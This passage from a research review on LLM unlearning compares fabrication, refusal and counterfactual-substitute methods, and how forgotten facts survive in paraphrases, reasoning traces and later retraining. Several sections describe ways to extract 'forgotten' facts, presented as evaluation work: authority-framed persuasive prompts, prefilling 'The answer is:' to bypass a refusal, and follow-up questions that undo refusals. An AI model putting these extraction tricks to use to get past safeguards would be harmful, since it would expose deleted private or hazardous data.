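| "I don't know" | 5% | 136 | 25 | 8 | 31 | 39% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 | 39% |
| R²MU | 1% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 3% |
| R²MU | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| R²MU | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 | under 1% |

On the two larger splits, models trained with each of the three methods that use GA fabricated more than 92% of their non-leaking answers. GradDiff also exceeded 92% on the smallest split, but with only ten answers. Once these models stopped giving the right answer, they almost never said that they didn't know.

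Fabrication was much less common as a share of all answers. On the 10% split, most answers still leaked the fact, so only 18% were fabricated after GA, 10% after GradDiff and 21% after GA with a KL term. A second model, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, forgot more and made up more. It fabricated 43% of all answers after GA, 50% after GradDiff and 34% with the KL term, where another 38% collapsed.

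The set-up probably favoured fluent answers. Maccoby and Wang applied the GA losses only to the words of the reasoning, so no loss directly degraded the final answer's grammar. They trained for at most five epochs and kept the last version whose utility was at least 0.6. This may explain why even GA without a retain loss rarely collapsed on the larger splits. They also gave no counts for the model before unlearning or for a retrained model, so some of the false answers may have predated unlearning.

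A second judge, GPT-4o, chose the same label as Claude for 94 of 100 answers. The sample drew evenly on six methods, including R²MU and REDaCT, whose answers were nearly all collapsed text or refusals. Such answers are easier to label than ones that mix true and false details, so the judges may agree less often on whether a mixed answer is a leak or a fabrication.

### Whether a wrong guess counts as success

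Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deletion request should produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. They see hallucination as an expected consequence of removing information, because a model without the evidence may produce a plausible guess. In their view, unlearning does not guarantee that the remaining answers will be true, and getting the model to abstain is a separate goal that needs its own name and tests. They accept that false answers may be undesirable when the request was about compliance or user trust.

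Judged against a retrained model, the GA model that fabricated 72 answers on the 10% split may have fabricated too few. Those 72 were 18% of its answers, while the retrained model that Yuan and colleagues tested fabricated 74% of its answers about forgotten authors. The two figures come from different models and judges, but the gap is large. The GA model's 324 leaked answers probably departed much further from retrained behaviour than its fabricated ones did.

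A wrong answer can still fail the retrained-model standard. Suppose a retrained model is asked many times for a father's job and answers "teacher" 30% of the time, "doctor" 25%, and one of dozens of other jobs the rest of the time. An unlearned model that answers "chef" 95% of the time also lacks the fact, but its answers are distributed very differently. The squeezing effect makes GA more likely to produce this kind of confident guess. A researcher would need to sample many answers, or compare probabilities, to tell the two cases apart.

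Gu and colleagues judge the answer by what it tells the user. They define honest unlearning through self-knowledge, which means recognising what the model does and doesn't know, and self-expression, which means stating this faithfully and consistently. They count three kinds of response as dishonest:

- The model confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact.
- It invents an explanation or a substitute.
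- It admits ignorance, then gives an answer when the user rephrases the question or asks again.

The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It also excludes a model that outputs "I don't know" while it still retains the fact, because that answer would be untrue.

Existing methods do badly on this test. On WMDP biosecurity questions, the model refused or expressed uncertainty 1.9% of the time before unlearning and 1.4% after RMU. After RMU, only 0.2% of questions got a refusal both at first and after a follow-up. Methods based on GA also had low refusal rates, even when the prompt included a strong reminder that the model could decline. These rates don't show how many of the other answers were false, since some could be leaks or gibberish.

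In multiple-choice tests, models unlearned with GA methods tended to avoid the first four options and choose the fifth, regardless of what it said. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as the fifth option, the models chose it often. They also often chose the fifth option when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the sentence about the weather 18% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

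The two standards can rank methods in opposite ways. Turani and colleagues compared their steering method with a control that recognised the same questions but told the model to refuse to answer. On the 1% split with the 1B model, the steered model had a forget quality of 0.77, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the refusing model scored 0.003. Steering came closer to the retrained model, though it sometimes produced false answers. Neither method would count as honest unlearning, since the refusing model still contained the facts it was meant to forget.

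Part of the conflict comes from how the original model learned to answer, because TOFU gives models little practice at admitting ignorance. Maccoby and Wang found that only four of the 400 reference answers in the 10% split say that the information isn't available. A model retrained on the other authors learns to answer nearly every question with a specific fact, and it does the same for people it has never heard of. If the original training had taught the model to admit ignorance about unfamiliar people, a retrained model would probably do so too, and an unlearned model that matched it well would also be honest.

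### False claims about real people

TOFU uses fictitious authors, so a false answer about them harms nobody. If a real person asks a developer to delete their address, the unlearned model might give somebody else's address instead. A false job title might matter little, but a false criminal record or diagnosis could cause the person to lose work. Claims about private people are also harder to check than claims about celebrities, because the model's answer may be the only one a reader finds.

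Under the retrained-model standard, a false guess counts as a match if a retrained model would also have guessed, however much the guess harms the person. But the General Data Protection Regulation also requires personal data to be accurate, so a false substitute could give the person a new reason to complain.

Kim and colleagues build a forget set, the claims to be removed, by asking the model what it knows about a person. They include a false claim if the model repeats it consistently, because users will still see it. To test consistency, they sample several answers to each question and drop the claim if the answers contradict it too strongly. A false answer that replaces a fact in one round of unlearning could therefore become a target in the next. If the model guesses something different each time, the test may drop the claim, although each user still reads a false statement.

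Developers can't solve the problem by putting every possible falsehood in the forget set. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the average probability of retained answers fell to 0.41 after 60 steps, compared with 0.66 without them. There was no knowledge of the added facts to remove, so GA's updates mostly damaged other knowledge.

When a question concerns a private person, "I don't know" is usually a safer answer than a confident guess, but giving that answer only for one person could reveal that the model was once trained on their data. A model that gave it for every private person, instead of guessing, would avoid both problems. Most unlearning methods, however, handle one person at a time.

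### False medical facts

The case against guessing is stronger for medical questions. Gu and colleagues use the example of Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller its maker withdrew because of serious heart risks. After RMU, a model invented a description of the drug, with nothing to warn the reader. The repeated tokens after NPO are also useless, but a reader can see at once that something has gone wrong.

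An unlearned model could match a retrained model and still give harmful answers. A model that had never read about rofecoxib might infer from the ending "-coxib" that it resembles celecoxib, a painkiller that doctors still prescribe. It could then describe rofecoxib as an ordinary arthritis treatment and leave out the heart risk, which could hurt a patient who relied on the answer. Answering "I don't know" would at least give the patient a reason to ask a doctor.

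Gu and colleagues call it essential to unlearn such knowledge, but what the model knows about Vioxx includes why the drug was withdrawn. Removing the whole subject also removes that warning, along with any outdated advice to use the drug. If the concern is bad advice, the developer may do better to correct it than to make the model forget the drug.

A wrong answer about hazardous biology might waste an attacker's time. But the model also gives wrong answers to a laboratory worker who asks how to handle a pathogen safely, and a plausible mistake could expose that person to it.

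## Facts that survive in paraphrases, indirect questions and reasoning

A model that no longer gives the answer in the forget set may still state or use the same fact in another form. The table shows five forms of this residual knowledge, using the fact that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

| Form | What the model still does |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Calls her the daughter of a civil engineer and a mother without a job |
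| Part of a compound fact | Says that her father is an engineer but gives her mother a false job |
| Deducible fact | Names her father and, when asked about that man, says that he is a civil engineer |
| Association without the name | Links a description of her books to a parent in civil engineering |
| Reasoning trace | Writes "her father is a civil engineer" while reasoning, then answers "I don't know" |

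### What a loss on fixed wordings reaches

Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of particular words after a particular question. How far that change spreads depends on the similarity term in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Much of the update carries over to a reworded question that still names Hsiao Yun-Hwa and asks about her parents, but less carries over to a description of her books without her name, which is less similar to the training question. A paraphrased answer can even gain probability, because paraphrases are often among the likely alternatives to the original wording.

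Part of a compound fact can survive negative preference optimization (NPO) because the fading weight depends on the probability of the whole answer. Once the words for the mother's job have become very unlikely, training almost stops lowering the probability of "civil engineer" too.

The facts that imply a forgotten fact are answers to other questions, so the forget loss doesn't include them. If they are in the retain set, GradDiff makes the model more likely to produce them. A reasoning trace is also separate from the final answer, and the loss covers it only if the developer includes it.

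### The same question in a different frame

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how much the framing of a prompt matters. They trained four models to unlearn facts about Harry Potter and US senators, using either GA with a KL term or the fine-tuning method that Eldan and Russinovich introduced for Harry Potter. Each of the 300 prompts per subject had a direct version and three persuasive versions that appealed to emotion, logic or authority. In one authority version, the user addresses the model as a records official at Hogwarts, the school in the novels.

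The table shows factual recall after GA with KL.

| Model | Harry Potter, direct | Harry Potter, authority | Senators, direct | Senators, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 4.3% | 20.7% | 4.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.0% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 33.0% | 20.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.0% | 31.7% | 19.7% | 36.3% |

The authority version raised recall in all eight cases, by a factor of 1.7 to 4.8. Some of this increase may not be leakage. Under the published instructions, the judge models scored what percentage of a response was objectively verifiable. The instructions didn't include a reference answer, so a true statement about something else could count as recall. The authority prompts also tended to mention more people and places, so the models being tested had more subjects to make true statements about.

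### Entangled facts

The main question for Shah and colleagues was whether a fact's connections to other facts predict its survival. They built a graph that links characters or senators who appear together in the source text, then gave each prompt an entanglement score:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions the entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is that entity's distance in the graph from the nearest prominent figure. A mention of Harry Potter adds 1, and a mention of someone two links away adds 0.72. The score therefore rises mainly with the number of names in the prompt.

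The judges divided each response into three shares that add up to 100%: factual recall, non-factual content (plausible but wrong) and hallucination (fabricated, off-topic or incoherent). The table shows how entanglement was related to two of these shares. The regression rows give the change in the log-odds of each outcome when the entanglement score rises by one unit.

| Measure | Before unlearning | Eldan and Russinovich's method | GA with KL |
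|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with recall | +0.39 to +0.51 | +0.16 to +0.33 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Regression effect on recall | +0.89 | +0.27 | −0.57 |
| Regression effect on hallucination | −0.87 | −0.24 | +0.58 |

Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores produced more facts and fewer hallucinations. After GA with KL, the relationship reversed. A one-unit rise in the score cut the odds of recall by 43% and raised the odds of hallucination by 78%. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so GA damages those weights repeatedly.

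The opposite movements are partly arithmetic, since any loss of recall must increase at least one of the other two shares. Hallucination here includes incoherent text, so some of its increase may be collapse rather than fluent invention. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

To test for a causal effect, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to add or remove names. After GA with KL, adding names to low-scoring prompts cut recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and removing names from high-scoring prompts raised it from 0.37 to 0.62. Both changes fit the reversal, but the starting values don't, because the high-scoring prompts had almost three times the recall of the low-scoring ones before the rewriting. The authority prompts don't fit it either, since they had the highest average entanglement but produced more recall than the direct ones.

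Some rewrites also changed the content. One expanded a sentence about Ted Kennedy voting against a bill into a claim about the 2003 Medicare act, and listed Paul Wellstone, who had died in 2002, among the other opponents. The reversed correlation appeared for every model and subject, but the evidence that entanglement causes it is weak.

### Associations that work without the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) removes the name from the question. Each question describes a person through one fact, and the model has to choose another fact about the same person from four options. For example, the question may describe the founder of the Boring Company, while the right option describes the person who supplied the idea and early money for SolarCity. The model has to connect the two facts through Elon Musk, whom neither names. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and field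 from within 25 years, so the model can't easily rule them out by pronoun or period.

For the main unlearning test, the forget set contained 300 questions and answers that named Musk. Maharjan and Liu then tested the unlearned models only on nameless questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying him, so the original scores are 100% by construction. They used these measures:

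- Direct perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on the forget-set answers. A value of 2.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.5 tokens, and a higher value means that the known answers have become less likely.
- Indirect accuracy is the share of nameless questions about Musk that the model answers correctly. Guessing would give 25%.
- The latent entity leakage rate is the share of reasoning traces on those questions that contain Musk's name.
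- Neighbour accuracy is the score on similar questions about people outside the forget set.
- General perplexity measures uncertainty on ordinary text, where lower is better.

The method that the paper calls gradient difference is GA with a KL penalty, and the table labels it that way.

| Model and method | Direct perplexity | Indirect accuracy | Leakage rate | Neighbour accuracy | General perplexity |
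|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| GA | 128 | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| GA with KL | 70 | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| NPO with KL | 2,531 | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| GA | $4.8\times10^{10}$ | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| GA with KL | $2.1\times10^{9}$ | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
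| NPO with KL | 6,731 | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

After GA, Qwen still named Musk in nearly every trace and answered well above chance. Llama mostly stopped naming him, but its accuracy on other people also fell by about half. After NPO, Llama's scores for Musk and his neighbours were almost the same, so there was little sign that it had forgotten Musk in particular.

The leakage rate counts a trace that names the person even if the final answer is wrong. The test prompt also encourages naming, because it tells the model to work out which real person the question and each option describe. For Qwen after GA, the two percentages imply that the model named Musk but chose the wrong option on at least 35% of the questions. It could still identify him from a description, but often couldn't use that to reach the other fact.

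Maharjan and Liu tested whether writing the name helps the model to answer. They took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to write the name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. This suggests that writing the name helps, although the instruction could also have disrupted Qwen's reasoning in other ways.

The contrast with direct questions is also less clear in word overlap than in perplexity. GA barely changed the overlap between Qwen's direct answers and the reference answers, which fell from 0.31 to 0.27. NPO lowered it to 0.11, but also lowered the overlap on retained answers from 0.27 to 0.10, so the drop wasn't specific to Musk.

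Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO test with people of different prominence. The leakage rates were 74% for a well-known tennis player and 77% for a well-known actor. For little-known people, the rate was zero in all three fields, but indirect accuracy was between 60% and 90%. Maharjan and Liu infer that the model links the two facts directly, without going through a name. If so, a filter that searches the output for a person's name would miss the leak. The results for little-known people are probably based on very few questions, since the benchmark has only about 8 to 11 for each of them.

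### Facts that others imply

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe a family in which Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model may lose this fact but retain the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Under the rules in their dataset, those two facts imply the lost one.

They call a fact $k$ deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what remains:

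$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R)$$

$K$ is the set of facts the model knew, $U$ is the set it has forgotten, and $R$ is a set of logical rules. $\Omega$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under $R$. Unlearning a fact $k$ is superficial if the model forgets $k$ but $k$ is still in $\Omega$.

A minimal deep unlearning set, $U^*$, is a set of facts whose removal blocks every route to $k$, with no fact in it that could safely stay. There may be several such sets, so recall uses the one that the method has covered best:

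$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. Suppose a model knows ten facts, including the three about this family, and the target can be deduced only from the two supporting facts. Removing the target and either supporting fact is then enough to prevent the model from deducing the target.

| Facts forgotten | Recall | Accuracy |
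|---|---|---|
| Target only | 50% | 100% |
| Target and Wyatt's father | 100% | 100% |
| Target, Wyatt's father and Camila's husband | 100% | 87.5% |

The dataset is much more interconnected than this example, with 400 family relationships among 100 invented people, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Finding the best set can be computationally intractable, so Wu and colleagues searched at random for different minimal sets. They found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of the facts.

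One study tested GA, NPO and two other methods on four models, asking each to forget a single fact. The methods removed the target fact without much damage, but they either had low recall or made the model lose more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Results were better on the larger models.

A model with low recall won't necessarily state the target, because someone still has to obtain and combine the supporting facts, or the model has to do so while answering. Deep unlearning is also a stricter standard than matching a retrained model. If the forget set contains only the sentence about Camila's child, a retrained model would still learn who Wyatt's father and Camila's husband are, so the target would remain deducible. To block the deduction, a developer has to delete facts that nobody asked to remove, including facts about other people.

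Rules about family relationships are also unusually exact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that real facts often support one another only in some contexts, and that a model may know a fact only partially. Its evaluation therefore accounts for the model's confidence and uses a strong language model as an adversarial judge. The method in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target fact to find the facts that support it, then selects which of them to remove.

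### Reasoning that gives the answer away

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added a written reasoning trace to every TOFU question. One question asks which award Xin Lee Williams, an invented author, won for a book. The trace names the Northern Star Award several times before the answer begins.

If $q$ is the question, $c$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the log-probability of the whole output splits in two:

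$$\log p(c,a\mid q)=\log p(c\mid q)+\log p(a\mid q,c)$$

GA on the answer alone lowers only the second term. It trains the model not to give the award's name after reasoning that has just stated it, but the loss doesn't penalize the reasoning itself. The model can then give an evasive answer after a reasoning trace that contains the fact.

Yoon and colleagues scored forgetting separately for answers and reasoning, from 0 to 1. A higher score means that less of the fact remains. Both scores combine word overlap and similarity in meaning. The answer score adds a test of whether the output implies the reference answer, and the reasoning score adds a rating by GPT-4o. Each cell in the table gives the answer score first, then the reasoning score.

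| Training | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA on the answer | 0.37 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.58 / 0.13 |
| GA on the reasoning | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| GA on both | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| "I don't know" as the answer, reasoning left alone | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.004 | 0.26 / 0.01 |

Training on "I don't know" answers left the widest gap between the answers and the reasoning. On the 1% split, the answers revealed little, but the reasoning was almost fully intact. GA on the reasoning alone affected the two more evenly and, on the smallest split, made the model forget more of the answers than GA on the answers did. This is probably because the model uses its reasoning to reach the answer, so disrupting the reasoning also disrupts the answer.

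The exact scores should be treated with some caution, because Maccoby and Wang consider the original measures potentially misleading and replaced them with ratings by a language model. When they reran GA on the reasoning, the reasoning scores were 0.46, 0.34 and 0.30 on the three splits, so the traces still revealed a good deal. When asked why the invented author Kalkidan Abera began writing about health, one unlearned model also gave the title of one of her books in its reasoning, although nobody had asked for it.

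A model can retain facts even when they don't appear in its reasoning trace. Yoon and colleagues also tested the models with reasoning switched off or cut to a short phrase. A model trained to refuse in both its reasoning and its answer appeared to have forgotten everything by the fourth epoch, but when it didn't reason first, its answers still shared many words with the correct ones. The experiments used only one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the size of this effect in other models is unknown.

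### Lost output and intact features

Further training can bring back facts that unlearning seemed to remove. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) therefore classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that performance on retained data also collapses. They applied GA to the model Yi-6B for 100 successive removal requests, using scientific abstracts and computer code. The table shows accuracy at three learning rates.

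| Learning rate | Text | Original | After GA | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | Forgotten | 78.9% | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | Retained | 65.5% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | Forgotten | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | Retained | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | Forgotten | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | Retained | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

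At the two lower rates, gradient ascent nearly destroyed performance on both the forgotten and the retained text, but further training restored both. The recovery on retained text is the better evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the further training included the forgotten text. At the highest rate, performance did not recover.

A model's output can collapse while most of the network still works, because the output is very sensitive to changes in the final layer. Suppose the correct token's logit is 2 higher than its only rival's, which gives it a probability of 88%. If a change in the final layer lowers that logit by 4, the probability falls to 12% and the model gives the wrong token. The earlier layers may still compute the same features as before, in which case a small correction to the final layer would restore the answer.

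Larger changes across many layers are harder to undo because each layer works on the altered output of the one before. In a simplified network of 32 linear layers, changing each layer's weights by up to 1% can shift the final output by at most 37% of the worst-case scale. With changes of up to 10%, the limit is about 20 times that scale. Xu and colleagues give a similar account, in which small updates mostly add up while large ones also compound.

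Their measurements of the network's internal activations fit this account. They measured how far the average activations moved along the two main directions of variation in the original model, averaged over all layers. On the forgotten text, the distance at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ was 11.5 after GA and 1.4 after further training. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it was 133 after GA and 105 after further training. Accuracy after GA was below 10% at both rates, but the distance was already much larger in the model that further training would not repair.

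Developers want forgetting to last and to leave other knowledge intact. Xu and colleagues came closest to this with a form of GradDiff that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and further training raised it only to 46.9%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", because the further training in this test was more limited and didn't include the forgotten text. Accuracy on the retained text also fell, from 65.5% to 55.9%, and recovered only to 58.3%.

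## Training the model to refuse or to give a chosen substitute

Gradient ascent (GA) leaves open what the model should say in place of a forgotten answer. Several remedies settle this by training the model towards a chosen response, which may be a refusal, a false answer or a vague one. For a question $q$ and a substitute $s$, the simplest objective is

$$\min_\theta\ -\log p_\theta(s\mid q)$$

Teaching the model to refuse or give a substitute is ordinary training, so the loss can't fall below zero and the gradient shrinks as the model learns the new response. Because probabilities add up to one, the model also becomes less likely to begin with the old answer.

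The loss has no term for how the model continues once it has started the old answer. A model that nearly always replies "I don't know" when asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in may still complete "She mainly writes in" with "English", so anyone who gets it to start the old answer can recover the fact.

### Refusals that leave the answer in place

Training a model to answer "I don't know" can remove very little of what it knows. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested this method on ten famous people from RWKU. They asked each question in nine paraphrases, with and without other questions before it, and counted a fact as known if the model gave it in any version. After refusal training, the model still gave 74.8% of the facts in direct questions and 89.1% in fill-in-the-blank sentences, compared with 78.6% and 91.0% for the original model on the same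 test. The text stayed fluent, and a judge rated the model's answers to general prompts about as good as before.

In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) tested a TOFU model trained to say "I don't know". It leaked little when they drew 100 answers to each question, but much more when they bypassed the refusal's opening words by making it start with "The answer is:".

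An ordinary follow-up question can undo a refusal. Gu and colleagues asked models about hazardous biology and, after each refusal, asked again in mild terms. The table shows the percentage of all questions that the model refused. BLUR, like representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's activations.

| Training | Refused at first | Refused both times | Share of refusals that held |
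|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

RMU had already removed most of the knowledge that multiple-choice questions could detect, so the model probably made up many of the answers it gave after a follow-up. When Gu and colleagues gave refusal training to a model that had not been through RMU, it refused fairly often but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, which means it was refusing to answer questions about things it still knew.

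ReVa, their own method, trains the model's internal state instead of its words. They took 20 prompts that the RMU model had refused and extracted the direction $r$ in its activations that went with refusing. Training then moves the activations $h_t$ on forget-set text towards that direction:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\lVert h_t-c\,r\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text and $c$ is a fixed scale. RMU uses the same kind of loss with a random direction. ReVa took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training, and the model's honesty scores on other questions rose. The model still failed to refuse almost 40% of the forgotten questions at the first attempt. One mild follow-up is also a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

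### False answers as the target

Counterfactual training teaches the model a false answer. In the best-known early example, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) replaced names and expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books with generic ones and trained the model on the altered text. The approach suits a fictional world with distinctive names, but Gu and colleagues doubt that it extends naturally to a broad subject such as hazardous biology.

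The method can also reduce knowledge the model should keep. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for it on the MUSE news articles. The model's score for knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget fell from 63.9 to 21.2, below the 33.1 of a model retrained without them. Its score for the articles it was meant to retain also fell, from 55.2 to 28.3.

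Newer methods have a language model write the false answers. *CiPO* (2026), a method for reasoning models, prompts the model for a plausible wrong answer that changes every fact, then for short, confident reasoning that leads to it. Each prompt includes only one question, so the prompts don't ensure that two false answers about the same person are consistent.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, measured what such training does to everything else. They divided two kinds of damage by the amount of forgetting achieved:

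$$C_r=\frac{\text{accuracy lost on the retain set}}{\text{accuracy lost on the forget set}},\qquad C_h=\frac{\text{drop in the HaluEval score}}{\text{accuracy lost on the forget set}}$$

HaluEval is a large set of hallucination tests unrelated to the forgotten people, and its score here is the share of items without a hallucination. The original Llama 3 8B scored 0.71 and the original Mistral 7B 0.82. The last three methods in the table use false answers. CFT trains on false passages, DPO-CF trains the model to prefer false text to the true text, and AltPO does something similar with question–answer pairs.

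| Method | Llama: retain cost | Llama: HaluEval | Llama: hallucination cost | Mistral: retain cost | Mistral: HaluEval | Mistral: hallucination cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Refusal training | 0.44 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.54 | 0.92 | −0.44 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
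| DPO-CF | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| CFT | 1.30 | 0.38 | 1.09 | 1.60 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The hallucination costs for Llama are calculated from the score changes in the paper. The paper prints higher costs for CFT (1.235) and DPO-CF (0.499) than those changes give, but the ranking is the same with either set of figures.

Ye and colleagues call the extra errors hallucination spillover. They think a model repeatedly rewarded for false statements about a few people learns to make things up in general. On Llama, all three counterfactual methods lowered the HaluEval score by at least 0.25, against about 0.05 for GA and NPO. Results were less uniform on Mistral, where CFT lowered the score by 0.11, hardly more than DPO with refusals did. CFT's cost there is high mainly because it achieved so little forgetting. The negative costs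 for refusal training on Llama may not be real improvements, because Ye and colleagues suspect that refusing too much raises a model's HaluEval score.

Contradictions among the false texts explain part of the damage to knowledge the model should retain. If one passage says Stephen King was born in Beijing and another says London, training on each partly undoes the other. Ye and colleagues compared the gradients of pairs of passages about the same person. Fewer than 10% of pairs had opposing gradients when the passages were true, but nearly half did when they were false. They then wrote a single consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it and rejected any that deviated, which left almost no pairs with opposing gradients.

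Accuracy on the forget set fell from 0.49 with the inconsistent passages to 0.38 with the consistent ones, while retained accuracy barely changed. Relative to the original model's scores, the retain cost fell from about 0.80 to 0.65, still more than twice GA's. A model trained on a mixture with 90% consistent passages forgot no more than one trained on the fully inconsistent set. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was unchanged, so consistency didn't make the model more truthful. The developer also has to pay for the extra writing and checking.

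Counterfactual training therefore avoids gibberish by deliberately teaching the model to give fabricated answers. If a real person has asked for deletion, the developer is choosing a falsehood about them and training the model on it.

### Vague and safe answers

A substitute can be uninformative without being false. ReLearn, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, trains the model to answer a question about someone's email address by saying that people can reach her through conventional electronic channels. A language model writes the training data in three steps:

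1. It varies each forgotten question by rewording it, adding context or noise, or asking for the fact in another form.
2. It writes a relevant but vague answer to each version.
3. It checks every answer for private details and rewrites those that fail.

The objective adds ordinary training on these answers to ordinary training and a KL penalty on the retain set:

$$\min_\theta\ L(\tilde D_F\cup D_G)+L(D_R)+\mathrm{KL}(D_R)$$

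$\tilde D_F$ is the rewritten forget set, which includes sentence-completion exercises, and $D_G$ is general question-and-answer data. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on a dataset of invented private details. GPT-4o rated the fluency and relevance of answers to the forgotten questions from 1 to 5.

| Method | Forgotten | Retained | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 100% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
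| NPO with training on retained data | 98% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| NPO with KL | 80% | 29% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| ReLearn | 85% | 74% | 4.9 | 4.1 |

ReLearn kept the text fluent and retained far more knowledge. The evidence of forgetting is weaker, because the measure counts a fact as forgotten if the answer mentions few of its key names or contradicts it. A vague answer therefore passes even if the model could still give the fact. A role-playing prompt designed to break safeguards didn't bring the facts back, which is somewhat better evidence. A reader may also take a vague answer for evasion, because it doesn't admit ignorance.

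Pang and colleagues mix safe answers with GA instead of replacing it. For each forgotten answer they choose $K-1$ safe ones, such as similar answers from the retain set or "I don't know". A smoothing rate $r$ sets the balance:

$$\min_\theta\ -\Big(1-r+\frac{r}{K}\Big)L_F-\frac{r}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}L_k$$

$L_F$ is the prediction loss on the forgotten answer, and $L_k$ is the loss on a safe one. With $r=0$, this is plain gradient ascent. A negative $r$ trains the model on the safe answers, while a positive $r$ suppresses them too. With four safe answers and $r=-2$, the loss on the forgotten answer has a weight of −2.6, and the loss on each safe answer has a weight of +0.4.

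The weights add up to −1 however negative $r$ becomes, so the training against the forgotten answer always outweighs the training on safe answers, and the loss for the forgotten answer still has no lower bound. In the experiments, collapse became less severe but didn't disappear. Unlearning a Harry Potter book raised OPT-2.7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16 to about $10^{71}$ with GA and to 670,000 with $r=-2$. Llama-2-7B did better, and its perplexity rose from 9 to 47 with GA and to 11.5 with $r=-0.4$.

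Forgetting improved in some settings. On the 1% split of TOFU, the best choice of $r$ raised OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40. Llama-2-7B stayed at 0.007 when the safe answers came from the retain set, but reached 0.27 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. On the MUSE news articles, the score for retained knowledge was 1.9, compared with zero for GA and 55.0 for a retrained model. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because the benchmark only requires a score above zero.

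### A bounded loss towards a refusal

JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, trains the model to say "No idea". It replaces the usual prediction loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two distributions with their average and can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69:

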